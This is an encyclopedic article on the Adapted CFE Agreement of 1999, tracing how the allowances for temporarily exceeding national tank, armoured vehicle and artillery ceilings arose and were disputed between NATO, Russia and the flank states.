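# Temporary deployments above territorial ceilings in the Adapted CFE Agreement

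## The CFE Treaty's ceilings and why states wanted exceptions

Members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped five kinds of heavy weapons between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. On 19 November 1999, its thirty members signed the adapted agreement in Istanbul, which revised the treaty to reflect the end of the Warsaw Pact. The adapted agreement set a ceiling on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on each country's territory. It also allowed countries to exceed that ceiling temporarily, by up to 153 tanks as a rule and, for some of them, by up to 459 in "exceptional circumstances", with similar allowances for the other two weapon types.

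The adapted agreement never entered into force, so no government ever legally used its allowances for temporary deployments above the ceilings. Governments still argued about them, because disputes kept arising under older rules and political promises over how long foreign forces could stay in a country and still honestly be called temporary.

### What the 1990 treaty limited

The signatories' aim, stated in the preamble, was to make surprise attacks and major offensives in Europe impossible (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993, the British edition of the text). An army planning to overrun its neighbour by surprise needs its tanks and guns near the border before anyone notices. If a treaty limits the number and location of these weapons, and inspectors check, the attacker has to break the limits first, and the build-up warns the defender.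 NATO's more specific worry was that the Soviet Union had far more of these weapons than anyone else in Europe.

The definitions are fairly technical, but the three ground categories recur in every later dispute:

- A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle.
- Armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) are armoured personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles with a cannon of 20 millimetres or more, and "heavy armament combat vehicles", which carry a gun of 75 millimetres or more without meeting the definition of a tank.
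- Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres and above.

Combat aircraft and attack helicopters made up the other two categories.

Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 ACVs, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in the treaty area. No single country could own more than roughly a third of the combined total, which for tanks meant 13,300.

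Beyond these totals, the treaty limited where each alliance could keep its weapons, though only for ground weapons. Negotiators drew nested zones around the middle of Europe. In the innermost zone, which covered Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, each alliance could have 7,500 tanks in active units. The next zone allowed 10,300, including those in the innermost zone. The third allowed 15,300, including stored tanks. The remaining 4,700 of the overall 20,000 were each alliance's tank limit for the flank, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, from Norway and the Leningrad region down to Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Turkey and the Caucasus. Without a separate flank limit, either alliance could have moved forces out of the centre and massed them at the edges to go around it.

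The CFE Treaty worked as a disarmament measure. In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a section of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Graef credits it with the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons, though he adds that estimates start at 50,000, depending on the period counted.

The ceilings were designed for two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved before the treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992. In May 1992 the Soviet Union's successor states met in Tashkent and divided its share of the weapons, according to the chronology kept by NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms control treaties. The treaty also placed countries that had signed the Warsaw Treaty of 1955 in the eastern group, so Polish tanks would still count as eastern after Poland joined NATO.

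The *ACDA Fact Sheet on CFE Treaty* (1996), a note from the American arms control agency reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy, records that on 1 December 1996 the thirty members agreed to start talks the following month on a new structure for the treaty. The matter became urgent that same December, when NATO decided to invite its first new members from the east. By the time the leaders signed the adapted agreement in Istanbul, the White House was warning in a fact sheet, also reprinted there, that the treaty "would atrophy" without adaptation.

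### One ceiling for the owner, another for the ground

The adapted agreement replaced blocs and nested zones with two ceilings for each country. The national ceiling limits how much equipment a country owns across the treaty area. The territorial ceiling limits how much equipment is on a country's soil, whoever owns it. For example, a German tank on exercise in Poland would count against Germany's national ceiling and Poland's territorial ceiling.

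The tables in the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), the official text that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe holds, give these figures for tanks:

| Country | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 | 289 |
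| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| Norway | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | no territory in the area | |

If Germany filled its national ceiling and kept all of those tanks at home, its territorial ceiling would still leave room for 1,260 allied tanks. The United States needed that room. It and Canada have no territory between the Atlantic and the Urals, so their 1,812 and 77 tanks had to fit under other countries' territorial ceilings. The differences between the two ceilings add up to room for 2,532 foreign tanks, several hundred more than the North American total. But all of that room is in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Spain and France. In every country east of Germany, the two ceilings are equal.

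A country whose national and territorial ceilings were equal could still host foreign tanks if it kept fewer of its own. If Poland had 1,500 tanks at home, for example, 230 allied tanks could come in without breaking any limit. This gap between the weapons present and the territorial ceiling is the headroom, and it changes whenever a country scraps or buys equipment. In practice there was a good deal of it. *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, puts the holdings of NATO's 22 CFE members in January 2007 at 61,281 weapons, against a combined limit of 101,697 under the original treaty. These totals combine all five weapon categories and all 22 countries, so they don't show whether a particular host had space for an armoured brigade in a particular month. They do suggest that by 2007 the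 ceilings were less restrictive than one would expect from the diplomacy around them.

Aircraft and helicopters had national ceilings but no territorial ones. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia pressed for territorial ceilings on them throughout the talks, and NATO refused.

### Subceilings, consent and the Joint Consultative Group

The adapted agreement kept the flank limits but applied them to a smaller area. Russia had objected to the flank since the early 1990s because the old zone lines now cut through its territory and restricted where it could put its army. Ukraine had the same complaint. In 1996 the members agreed on the Flank Document, which shrank the area without changing the numerical limits within it. The adapted agreement then turned the remaining flank limits into territorial subceilings, which are lower caps on part of one state's land. Russia could have 6,350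 tanks on its European territory, but only 1,300 of them in the Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts, excluding some areas. The subceilings there were 2,140 for ACVs and 1,680 for artillery. Ukraine could have 4,080 tanks, with no more than 400 of them in the Odessa oblast (province).

Host consent was the second constraint, and for several of Russia's neighbours it mattered more than any numerical ceiling. Under the adapted agreement, a foreign army's tanks may be on a member's territory only in conformity with international law, with the host's explicit consent, or under a relevant UN Security Council resolution. Graef reads the clause as requiring either consent or a resolution. The host must consent in advance, and its consent must remain in effect for as long as the forces stay. A host that withdraws consent can therefore make a deployment unlawful even if the ceilings permit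 it.

All the treaty's members sat on the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, where they could raise suspected violations and try to settle differences over what the text meant. Under the adapted agreement, they would also have received the explanatory report that a state owed whenever a deployment on its territory exceeded the ceiling. The agreement lists the group's tasks with verbs such as "address", "consider" and "seek to resolve". Nothing on that list gives the group the power to rule that a deployment has gone on too long or to order it to leave.

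### The trouble with a strict cap

Norway borders Russia and has a territorial ceiling of 170 tanks, equal to its national ceiling. The low limit benefits Russia because it prevents NATO from quietly turning northern Norway into a staging area, but it is a serious problem for a Norwegian government that expects an attack. If Norway's own army has filled the ceiling, the arrival of even one allied tank would break the treaty. A large peacetime exercise to practise such reinforcement would also break it.

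The ordinary procedure for changing a ceiling was little use in a crisis to a state that needed a brigade within three weeks. A country that wanted a higher territorial ceiling had to give 90 days' notice and find another country willing to lower its own by the same amount. Without everyone's consent, it could raise its tank ceiling in any five-year period by at most 40 tanks or 20 percent, whichever was greater, and never by more than 150 tanks. For Norway, that limit was 40 tanks, and because Norway belongs to the old flank, the matching cut had to come from another flank country.

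The negotiators wanted flexible ceilings, but any exception that lets a threatened country's allies send forces also lets in forces that its neighbours fear. To Moscow, a battalion that reassures Warsaw is the forward basing that the ceilings were supposed to prevent. The Russian parliament recorded this worry when it approved the adapted agreement in 2004. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (the Netherlands is the depositary, the government that keeps the official record) includes the parliament's statement, which lists circumstances that might threaten Russia's supreme interests. One is the "simultaneous or subsequent use" by several states of the right to temporary deployment, in a manner inconsistent with the agreement's goals. Permitted excesses could add up if several countries each hosted one at the same time,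 or if one deployment followed another in the same place until the presence was effectively permanent.

The Arms Control Association and NTI both point out that the agreement doesn't define "temporary", which left states room to interpret it. States had to report forces above a ceiling at regular intervals, but the agreement set no date by which the excess had to end.

### How the regime ended

The adapted agreement needed ratification by all thirty members. Dutch records list three ratifications: Belarus on 4 October 2000, Kazakhstan on 14 November 2003 and Russia on 6 December 2004. Ukraine also ratified but never deposited the papers, so its ratification had no legal effect. No NATO member ratified. The allies said they would wait until Russia had kept the promises it made at Istanbul to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia answered that those were separate political commitments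 with no bearing on ratification. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 without any CFE limits, because the original treaty had no procedure for admitting new members and they could not join the adapted one until it entered into force.

In June 2007 Russia called an extraordinary conference and asked, among other things, for the adapted agreement to take effect or at least apply provisionally. The request failed, and the next month Russia gave notice that it would suspend the original treaty from 12 December 2007. In statements collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the United States, Canada, Türkiye and the Czech Republic objected that the treaty has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia replied in 2008 that the right to withdraw includes the lesser right to suspend.

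From then on Russia sent no detailed data and accepted no inspections. In November 2011 the United States and its allies in turn stopped sending data to Russia and accepting Russian inspectors, though the United States and Britain promised in their notices to keep to the numerical limits. Russia went on attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015.

During the war in Ukraine, Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 9 June 2023 and ceased to be a party on 7 November 2023. (NTI dates the withdrawal to 10 May, when President Putin opened the domestic procedure.) On 7 November, NATO's members announced that they would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". They had denied in 2007 that the treaty had a suspension clause, so they needed another legal basis. The United States relied in its note on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under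 which a fundamental change of circumstances can justify suspension. The change was Russia's invasion together with its withdrawal. Several allies chose suspension over withdrawal expressly so that they could resume the treaty later.

The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023, the German one on 8 April 2024, and the Polish and Spanish ones later that year. Outside NATO, Georgia suspended in November 2023, Belarus and Moldova gave notice in June 2024, and Kazakhstan gave notice in December 2025, the latest entry in the Dutch record. Of the 29 countries that formally remain parties, 26 have now suspended the treaty. The other three are Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, and Graef writes that Ukraine effectively stopped implementing the treaty when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. President Zelensky has since signed a decree suspending one part of the regime, the 1996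 Flank Document, and with it the limit of 400 tanks in Odessa, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*.

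## Where the temporary allowances came from, 1990-1999

The allowance of 153 tanks already appeared in Article V of the 1990 treaty, which set the flank limits and let each alliance exceed them temporarily. Governments changed sides over such exceptions during the 1990s. In 1996 Russia wanted generous use of temporary deployments in and around the Caucasus, while its neighbours wanted strict rules. In 1998, when the dispute was over NATO reinforcements for Poland and Hungary, Russia wanted strict rules.

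### The flank allowance of 1990

Article V, as reproduced on the American military affairs website GlobalSecurity.org, let each alliance keep 4,700 tanks, 5,900 ACVs and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units on the flank. Its members could also deploy up to 459 more tanks, 723 more ACVs and 420 more artillery pieces "on a temporary basis" to the alliance's own flank states. No more than a third of these could go to any one state, which the article gave as 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces. NATO could therefore have put 153 tanks above the limit into each of Norway, Greece and Turkey at once, but not 200 into Norway alone.

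The adapted agreement has the same six numbers, with 153, 241 and 140 as the basic temporary deployment and 459, 723 and 420 as the maximum for an exceptional one. The negotiators very probably took them from Article V, because 459, 723 and 420 are unlikely to have been chosen twice independently. This is an inference from the matching numbers, not a finding based on a negotiator's account or a historian's research. The limits applied on a different scale, since in 1990 a whole alliance could add at most 459 tanks across the entire flank, while the adapted agreement allowed a single state outside the flank to host that many.

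Article V set no time limit on temporary deployments. The sender and the host both had to notify the other members of the numbers by the start of the deployment, and again within 30 days of the withdrawal, but they didn't have to give a purpose or an end date. The same negotiators did set deadlines elsewhere in the treaty. Weapons in transit through the area were exempt from the count for at most seven days, and a state that took tanks out of a monitored storage site generally had to return them within 42 days.

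The original treaty also left it unclear whether temporary deployments needed the host state's consent. Article IV barred a state from stationing forces on another member's territory without that member's agreement, but this rule covered weapons within the ordinary limits. Article V had no consent rule of its own for weapons above them. This became a problem when the Soviet Union broke up. The allowance covered deployments among members of the same group of states, and the eastern group now included Russia, Georgia, Moldova, Ukraine and Azerbaijan. Russia could argue that Article V let it deploy into countries that had just left the Soviet Union.

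### The 1996 clause on Russian deployments

Russia met its overall limits by the deadline of November 1995 but not its flank limits. Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* describes how the Russian army had to absorb troops returning from Central and Eastern Europe while it fought an uprising in Chechnya, which lies on the flank. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote, in papers that President Clinton sent to Congress (U.S. Senate, *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*, 1997), that the NATO allies had doubted some of Russia's claims about how much equipment it needed but agreed that the new borders and Russia's low ACV limit raised legitimate questions.

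The thirty members settled the matter at a review conference in Vienna on 31 May 1996. Their Flank Document gave Russia three more years, with these limits, as Walkling lists them:

| Limit on Russia | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old flank area, from May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Old flank area, from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Smaller new flank, from 31 May 1999 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |

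Russia could shed the excess by scrapping weapons or moving them out of the area. Two paragraphs of the document, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996), pointed to other options. One gave Russia the right to use the treaty's provisions on temporary deployment "to the maximum extent possible", both inside and outside its territory. The other gave it the same right to reallocate quotas, the shares of the Soviet entitlement that the successor states had divided at Tashkent. If Georgia gave up room for 50 tanks, for example, Russia could keep 50 more. Both paragraphs required "free negotiations" and full respect for the sovereignty of the states involved.

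Read strictly, the clause on deployments gave Russia nothing new. Lynn Davis, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told senators that it highlighted flexibilities open to every member and gave Russia no right to station forces on other members' territory. But the paragraph was written for Russia alone, which suggests it had a further purpose. Russian troops were already in Georgia and Moldova. If Russia could get them classed as a temporary deployment, it could keep up to 153 tanks in each country above its ordinary flank limit, and the treaty would accommodate garrisons that the host countries did not want.

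The diplomacy around the clause made the neighbours more suspicious. According to the Congressional Record for 14 May 1997, Senator Richard Lugar told the Senate that the United States had passed Russia a note offering to "facilitate or act as an intermediary for a successful outcome" in such negotiations. American officials said they wanted to put smaller countries on an equal footing with Russia, but for Russia a successful outcome meant permission to deploy. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that follows the former Soviet states, reported that month that the four countries feared flank concessions were being made in return for Russia's grudging acceptance of NATO enlargement. Washington and NATO were discussing the flank quotas with Moscow without them. Senator Joseph Biden raised the same suspicion at a hearing when he asked the administration, "did you sell out the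 Caucasus in order to get Poland in?"

Each of the four tried to protect itself with a statement of its own:

- Moldova declared in Vienna that its constitution made the country neutral and that it could not accept even a temporary deployment.
- Ukraine objected to the map. The document set Russia's limits for the flank as the Soviet Union had understood it in 1990, an area that took in Crimea and other parts of southern Ukraine. Ukraine stated that Russia's rights there did not extend to Ukrainian land.
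- Azerbaijan obtained a statement from the conference chairman that neither paragraph would apply to it, which Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997), on the Dutch government's legal portal, reproduces.
- Georgia insisted that any deployment or transfer of quotas must come from free negotiation and respect its constitution.

Georgia and Ukraine went further when the document was approved a year later. The depositary's record, Overheid.nl's *Final document of the first conference to review the operation*, includes a Georgian declaration asking the members to define "temporary deployment" by its purpose, frequency, duration and location. Until they did, Georgia would negotiate deployments on its territory only for peacekeeping and exercises. Ukraine objected to Russia's use of the allowance, adding that nobody could treat its consent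 to Russian weapons as irrevocable, but reserved its own right to use the allowance inside the new flank.

Russia replied on 14 May 1997 that other states' interpretations did not affect its rights, and that the Flank Document did not affect its bilateral negotiations and agreements on stationing Russian forces abroad in the flank zone. It called these points indispensable conditions of its approval. A year earlier it had warned that if the document's flexibilities had not materialised by 31 May 1999, it might use others that the conference had discussed but left out.

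In paragraph 14 of the 1996 conference's final document, all thirty members committed to examine the "different interpretations of temporary deployments" so that such deployments would not become indefinite. Turkey had pushed for this. It accepted a review of the rules on stored weapons, which interested Russia, on condition that the members also clarified temporary deployments, "in particular with regard to their duration".

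### The Senate's definition of "temporary"

The Flank Document needed the approval of all thirty members by 15 May 1997. US approval required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Foreign Relations Committee attached fourteen conditions. The committee's text is in the Congressional Record (1997). The committee said it was "alarmed" by parts of the American negotiating record, according to a speech in the Senate debate published by GovInfo.

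Condition 2 required the president to certify, before the United States could ratify, that NATO's sixteen governments had jointly affirmed that the document gave no state a right to station forces, or to deploy them temporarily, on another member's territory without "freely expressed consent". This closed the gap in Article V, at least for NATO. The resolution also defined free negotiations as negotiations without coercion or intimidation. Condition 3 required American mediators, in any talks under the two paragraphs, to protect the right of Moldova, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Georgia to refuse a Russian request or to accept it with conditions. In his floor speech, *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*, Hagel (1997) welcomed these conditions because they clarified wording that could be read as giving Russia special rights to intimidate its neighbours.

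Condition 11 required the president to certify that the United States had told every other member that it would "continue to interpret" a temporary deployment as one lasting days, weeks or at most a few months, not years. The word "continue" implied that the United States already held this view. The condition also committed the United States to seek a rule requiring any state that used the provision to give the Joint Consultative Group a statement of the deployment's purpose and intended duration, and of the weapons' origin and destination. Finally, the United States had to reject any attempt to justify a permanent deployment as a temporary one.

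The Senate approved the resolution by 100 votes to 0 on 14 May, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67*. Clinton (1997) made the certifications the same day in *Message to the Congress on Conditions to the Flank Document*. The American Society of International Law noted his reservations when it reprinted the resolution in *United States* (1997). He thought that several conditions, including 2, 3 and 11, shifted executive powers to the legislature. His objection was about who runs American diplomacy, and he did not dispute there that "temporary" meant months at most.

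The definition was clear, but it bound only the United States. The other members received it as information, and Russia had declared the same day that such interpretations changed nothing for it. Agreement was already fragile. The Jamestown Foundation's *CFE Treaty* recounts that on the day of the deadline, a senior Azerbaijani official was still saying that the final decision lay with President Heydar Aliyev. Azerbaijan approved in time, with a joint American-Azerbaijani statement on consent attached, and the Flank Document entered into force on 15 May.

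### Bargaining over the exception, 1997-1999

By then the talks on adapting the whole treaty had begun. NATO tabled its first proposals in Vienna on 20 February 1997, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE review* (1997) reports. One would have limited ground weapons in a central zone made up of Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Belarus, most of Ukraine and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Lugar, who broadly supported the proposals, worried that such a zone would make NATO's new members second-class allies. He also pointed out that Russia could mass forces in the Moscow military district, just outside the zone, while Ukraine could not respond in kind. He thought exceptions for joint exercises and emergency deployments, combined with enough headroom under the ceilings, might solve the problem for the allies.

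NATO's case for flexibility rested mainly on its promise to defend new members by reinforcing them when necessary, without permanently stationing additional substantial combat forces. This promise was credible to Poland only if the reinforcements could legally enter the country. NATO also wanted to hold large exercises on the new members' territory.

Russia opposed NATO enlargement but could not stop it, so it tried to limit the weapons deployed on the new members' territory. The Arms Control Association explained in November 1999 that territorial ceilings were valuable to Moscow because the new members had set theirs equal to their national ceilings, so enlargement could not raise the permitted total on their soil. Temporary deployments above the ceilings would partly undo this limit. In its note of May 1997, Russia had also offered restraint on the flank to the same extent, and for as long,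 as the members accepted ceilings on alliances and limits on additional permanent stationing. Poland called this linkage "artificial and unfounded".

The Joint Consultative Group agreed on an outline on 23 July 1997, published as *Decision Adopted by the States Parties to the Conventional Armed Forces* (1997). The group settled the change from bloc ceilings to national and territorial ones, and accepted in principle that states could exceed a territorial ceiling, with the host's express consent, for notified exercises, temporary deployments and peace missions under the UN or the OSCE. According to the Arms Control Association's *CFE Parties Agree on 'Basic Elements' For Negotiating Adaptation Accord*, the members still had to negotiate the definition of these exceptions, along with the procedures and verification for them. This postponed the examination of what "temporary" meant, which had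 been promised in 1996.

The outline also kept regional limits, including those on the flank, the British minister Tony Lloyd told Parliament (Hansard, 1997). Russia at first wanted all restrictions on its flank forces lifted, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Turkey, Norway and others replied that Russia could then, in theory, station its entire army in one region. The Hamburg institute IFSH notes that most members understood Russia's and Ukraine's objections to the flank limits, but the countries that would have faced the extra forces would not accept abolishing them.

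The flank states wanted any temporary exception on the flank to be small, because a large one would have recreated the same danger. They eventually got one that, according to RFE/RL, let states exceed the flank ceilings by one brigade. The restriction also applied to NATO's own flank members. Norway, with its ceiling of 170 tanks, could take in 153 more in an emergency but could not claim the larger exceptional amount.

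NATO tabled a joint proposal on the flank on 31 March 1998 (Hansard 1998), but the wider talks were deadlocked. In *Conventional arms control*, his chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Lachowski attributes the deadlock to controversy among the parties. In his chapter of the previous year, he had called the 1997 talks businesslike.

Exceptional temporary deployments were one point of dispute between NATO and Russia. On 8 December 1998 NATO offered assurances that it would not use them to station combat forces permanently, make them routine, or direct them against any country. The Arms Control Association's *Parties Aim to Complete CFE by November 1999* (1998) reports that Russia wanted numerical limits instead of reassurances and still opposed the exceptional category altogether. Russia's preference for numbers is understandable, because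 inspectors can count tanks, while whether a deployment is "routine" is a matter of opinion on which the deploying state would have the first say. Accounts of the dispute describe what the two sides wanted in principle but don't establish how many tanks each had in mind for the exceptions during 1998, so there are no opening figures to compare with the final 153 and 459.

The breakthrough came with a Joint Consultative Group decision in March 1999. Lachowski observes that NATO enlargement, and then Kosovo and Chechnya, were driving NATO and Russia apart at the time. Russia accepted exceptional deployments. In return, the Arms Control Association reported, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland pledged to lower their ceilings so that by the end of 2003 the national and foreign ground weapons allowed in each country would total less than its existing national entitlement. Russia also promised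 not to increase its holdings in Kaliningrad or on the northern flank.

The lower ceilings had some value for Russia because temporary deployments are added on top of them. If a country's ceiling falls by 150 tanks, a basic deployment of 153 brings the total back to roughly the old level. An exceptional deployment would still go well beyond that level, and the members agreed that several states could host one at the same time. Russia had therefore obtained a limit for each country but not for the region as a whole.

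Neither side was consistent about the principle. Wilcox's dissertation *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020), which draws on Russian negotiators' writings, argues that Moscow took the treaty seriously as a way to shape its security environment, and that the adapted version came about at its insistence. It also concludes that Russia finally abandoned the treaty because it wanted to dominate its immediate neighbourhood, increasingly with troops. This fits Russia's conduct in the talks, where it sought room for its own deployments in the Caucasus and tight limits on NATO's in Poland. In 1997 the US Senate required the government to seek a rule that states declare how long they intended a temporary deployment to last, and to insist that "temporary" never meant years. But the agreement that the United States and the 29 other members signed in Istanbul two years later set no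 maximum duration.

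## How far a ceiling could be exceeded, and by whom

A rewritten Article VII of the treaty and a new Protocol on Territorial Ceilings set the rules on temporary excesses. The protocol was a table of every country's limits with five footnotes. Any member with territory in the treaty area could exceed its territorial ceiling "on a temporary basis" for a military exercise or a temporary deployment. Luxembourg could exceed its ceiling by as many tanks as Germany could, but Norway and Georgia could each exceed theirs by only a third as many.

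### The basic and the exceptional amount

With a basic temporary deployment, a country could exceed its ceiling by up to 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces. In "exceptional circumstances", some countries could exceed theirs by up to 459 tanks, 723 ACVs and 420 artillery pieces. The larger figures include the basic amount, so a country that already had 153 extra tanks could take in 306 more. *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States* (Lachowski 2002) describes the basic amount as roughly a brigade and the exceptional one as up to three brigades or two NATO-type divisions. The weapon counts are a better guide than these loose comparisons, since two divisions would usually have about six brigades.

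For Poland, the figures in the official OSCE text work out like this:

| Most weapons allowed on Polish soil | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial ceiling | 1,730 | 2,150 | 1,610 |
| With a basic temporary deployment | 1,883 | 2,391 | 1,750 |
| With an exceptional temporary deployment | 2,189 | 2,873 | 2,030 |

These totals cover Polish and foreign weapons together, so the foreign share could be more than 459 tanks. If Poland had only 1,500 of its own tanks at home, its allies could bring in 230 under the ceiling and another 459 above it, or 689 in all.

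Only foreign weapons could lawfully take a whole country over its territorial ceiling, because the treaty does not allow a country's national ceiling to be higher than its territorial one (consolidated text in *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa*, Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series). Poland's own army, for example, would have had to exceed its national ceiling before it could exceed the territorial one.

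The host and the sending government both had to respect a territorial ceiling. The host had to limit the foreign weapons it let in, and every member had to limit the weapons it kept on other members' soil. If an army entered uninvited and took the total over the ceiling, the government that sent it, not the host, would be in breach, because the host answered only for forces it had permitted.

### Smaller allowances on the flank

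Eighteen of the thirty members, from Portugal to Kazakhstan, could host an exceptional deployment. Ten could host only a basic one: Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. All ten belonged to the old flank. The United States and Canada could send forces but had no territory in the area on which to host any. (One of Lachowski's tables lists Hungary with the flank states. The signed text puts it among the eighteen, which also fits his own account of what the Central European countries could host.)

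Norway could therefore have had at most 323 tanks on its soil, even in an emergency. Denmark, which was outside the flank, could have gone from 335 to 794. Moldova gave up even the basic amount at Istanbul because it did not want to give the Russian troops already there any legal basis for their presence.

The ban on exceptional deployments also applied to the territorial subceilings in Russia's flank regions and Ukraine's Odessa oblast. The extra weapons in these areas could also be the state's own. Russia could move tanks from elsewhere in the country into the Leningrad or North Caucasus military districts as a temporary deployment. A basic temporary deployment could raise its subceiling from 1,300 to 1,453 tanks and from 1,680 to 1,820 artillery pieces. In Odessa, Ukraine could go from 400 to 553 tanks, from 400 to 641 ACVs and from 350 to 490 artillery pieces.

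Russia could not exceed its flank subceiling for ACVs, even for an exercise. According to the Arms Control Association's *CFE Parties Outline Adapted Treaty; Limits to Allow NATO Growth*, Russia agreed in March 1999 to give up temporary ACV deployments in the smaller flank in return for a higher permanent limit there, which rose from 1,380 to 2,140. The increase of 760 vehicles was over three times the 241 that a basic temporary deployment would have added. The arrangement made reinforcement awkward, because Russia could temporarily send more tanks and artillery south but had to keep the vehicles that carry infantry within the limit of 2,140.

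Dunay suggests in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* that keeping the larger amount off the flank may have gone against Russia's interests but was a compromise Russia could accept. The same footnote also benefited Russia by keeping NATO from putting three brigades above the ceiling into Norway or Turkey.

### The same number for every host

Outside the flank, the allowance was the same for every country, whatever the size of its ceiling. Its effect varied enormously:

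| Host | Tank ceiling | Largest permitted excess | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 143 | 459 | 321% |
| Slovakia | 478 | 459 | 96% |
| Norway | 170 | 153 | 90% |
| Georgia | 220 | 153 | 70% |
| Hungary | 835 | 459 | 55% |
| Czech Republic | 957 | 459 | 48% |
| Poland | 1,730 | 459 | 27% |
| Germany | 4,704 | 459 | 10% |
| Turkey | 2,795 | 153 | 5% |

Kazakhstan had a ceiling of 50 tanks for the small part of its territory in Europe, and an exceptional deployment would have raised the total to 509. Iceland, which has no army, had a ceiling of zero, so even one allied tank on exercise there would have needed the temporary deployment allowance.

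The effect on Slovakia would have been larger still in the other two categories, at 106 percent above the ceiling for ACVs and 110 percent for artillery. Slovakia also had to keep some of its tanks in storage and could have no more than 376 in active units, so an exceptional deployment of 459 allied tanks would have outnumbered the Slovak army's active tanks.

There is a reasonable case for a flat number, because an ally that wants to help sends a brigade, and the brigade is the same size whether the host is large or small. If every country had instead received Poland's share of about 27 percent, Slovakia could have taken in only 127 extra tanks and Germany 1,248, although Germany was much further from any likely front. But the flat amount also made a small country's ceiling a poor guide to how much equipment might be deployed there. The protocol's table lists 478 tanks for Slovakia, but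 a Russian planner would have had to plan for 937.

### Exercises, deployments and the missing time limit

Exercises and deployments counted against the same allowance. If Norway were already hosting a deployment of 100 tanks above its ceiling, an exercise could add only 53 more. Outside the flank, a simultaneous exercise and deployment could together exceed the basic amount, up to 459 tanks, though any member could then call for a conference about it.

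It is less clear whether an exercise alone could use the larger amount. Article VII tied exercises to the same figures as deployments, but the larger figures applied only in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase that hardly fits exercises, which armies plan months ahead. In its fact sheet on the treaty, the Arms Control Association mentions exercises only with the smaller amount.

An exercise became a temporary deployment after 42 days above the ceiling. The rule also covered "successive" exercises, so a government couldn't avoid it by holding one exercise after another. The wording doesn't settle whether the 42 days had to be continuous. If three 40-day exercises were held a week apart, and the total fell back under the ceiling in each gap, none of them would have become a deployment under a continuous count, but the second would have become one on its third day if the days added up. The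 rest of the clause, under which the new label lasts "as long as" the excess continues, fits a continuous count somewhat better, but the Joint Consultative Group never had to decide the matter.

An exercise reclassified as a temporary deployment didn't have to end, and the number of weapons allowed stayed the same. The main consequence was that the states involved took on the reporting duties for deployments. The exercise could therefore continue indefinitely, because deployments had no maximum duration. As in 1990, the negotiators set deadlines for transit and storage but not for temporary deployments, which required only an update every two months until the excess ended. A country that hosted 153 extra tanks for ten years could have met this requirement with about sixty updates.

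The word "temporary" presumably excludes a permanent base. The American government had told the other members in 1997 that it took the word to mean a few months at most. Dunay, however, writes that states could exceed the limits "in the long term" so long as they kept to the permitted numbers, and he contrasts this with exercises, which he treats as limited in time. Dunay's reading fits the wording better, since Article VII caps the numbers but sets no time limit. The American reading fits the purpose of a ceiling, because an excess that lasts ten years is in practice a higher ceiling. Inspectors could count the tanks present but could not determine when a deployment had stopped being temporary.

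Article VII also limited the number of weapons, regardless of which unit owned them. One brigade that stayed for five years would have counted the same as ten successive brigades that each stayed for six months, and the agreement set no minimum gap between deployments.

The treaty did not define "exceptional circumstances" either. The Arms Control Association paraphrases the term as "times of crisis", and Lachowski writes of security crises, but the negotiators did not list qualifying events, such as an attack or a neighbour's mobilisation, or say who would judge whether circumstances were exceptional. The treaty's rules on extraordinary conferences use the same phrase, and they let any member that "considers" that such circumstances have arisen demand a meeting. For a deployment, the host and the sender would in practice have decided for themselves, and then had to explain their decision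 to a conference of all the members within days.

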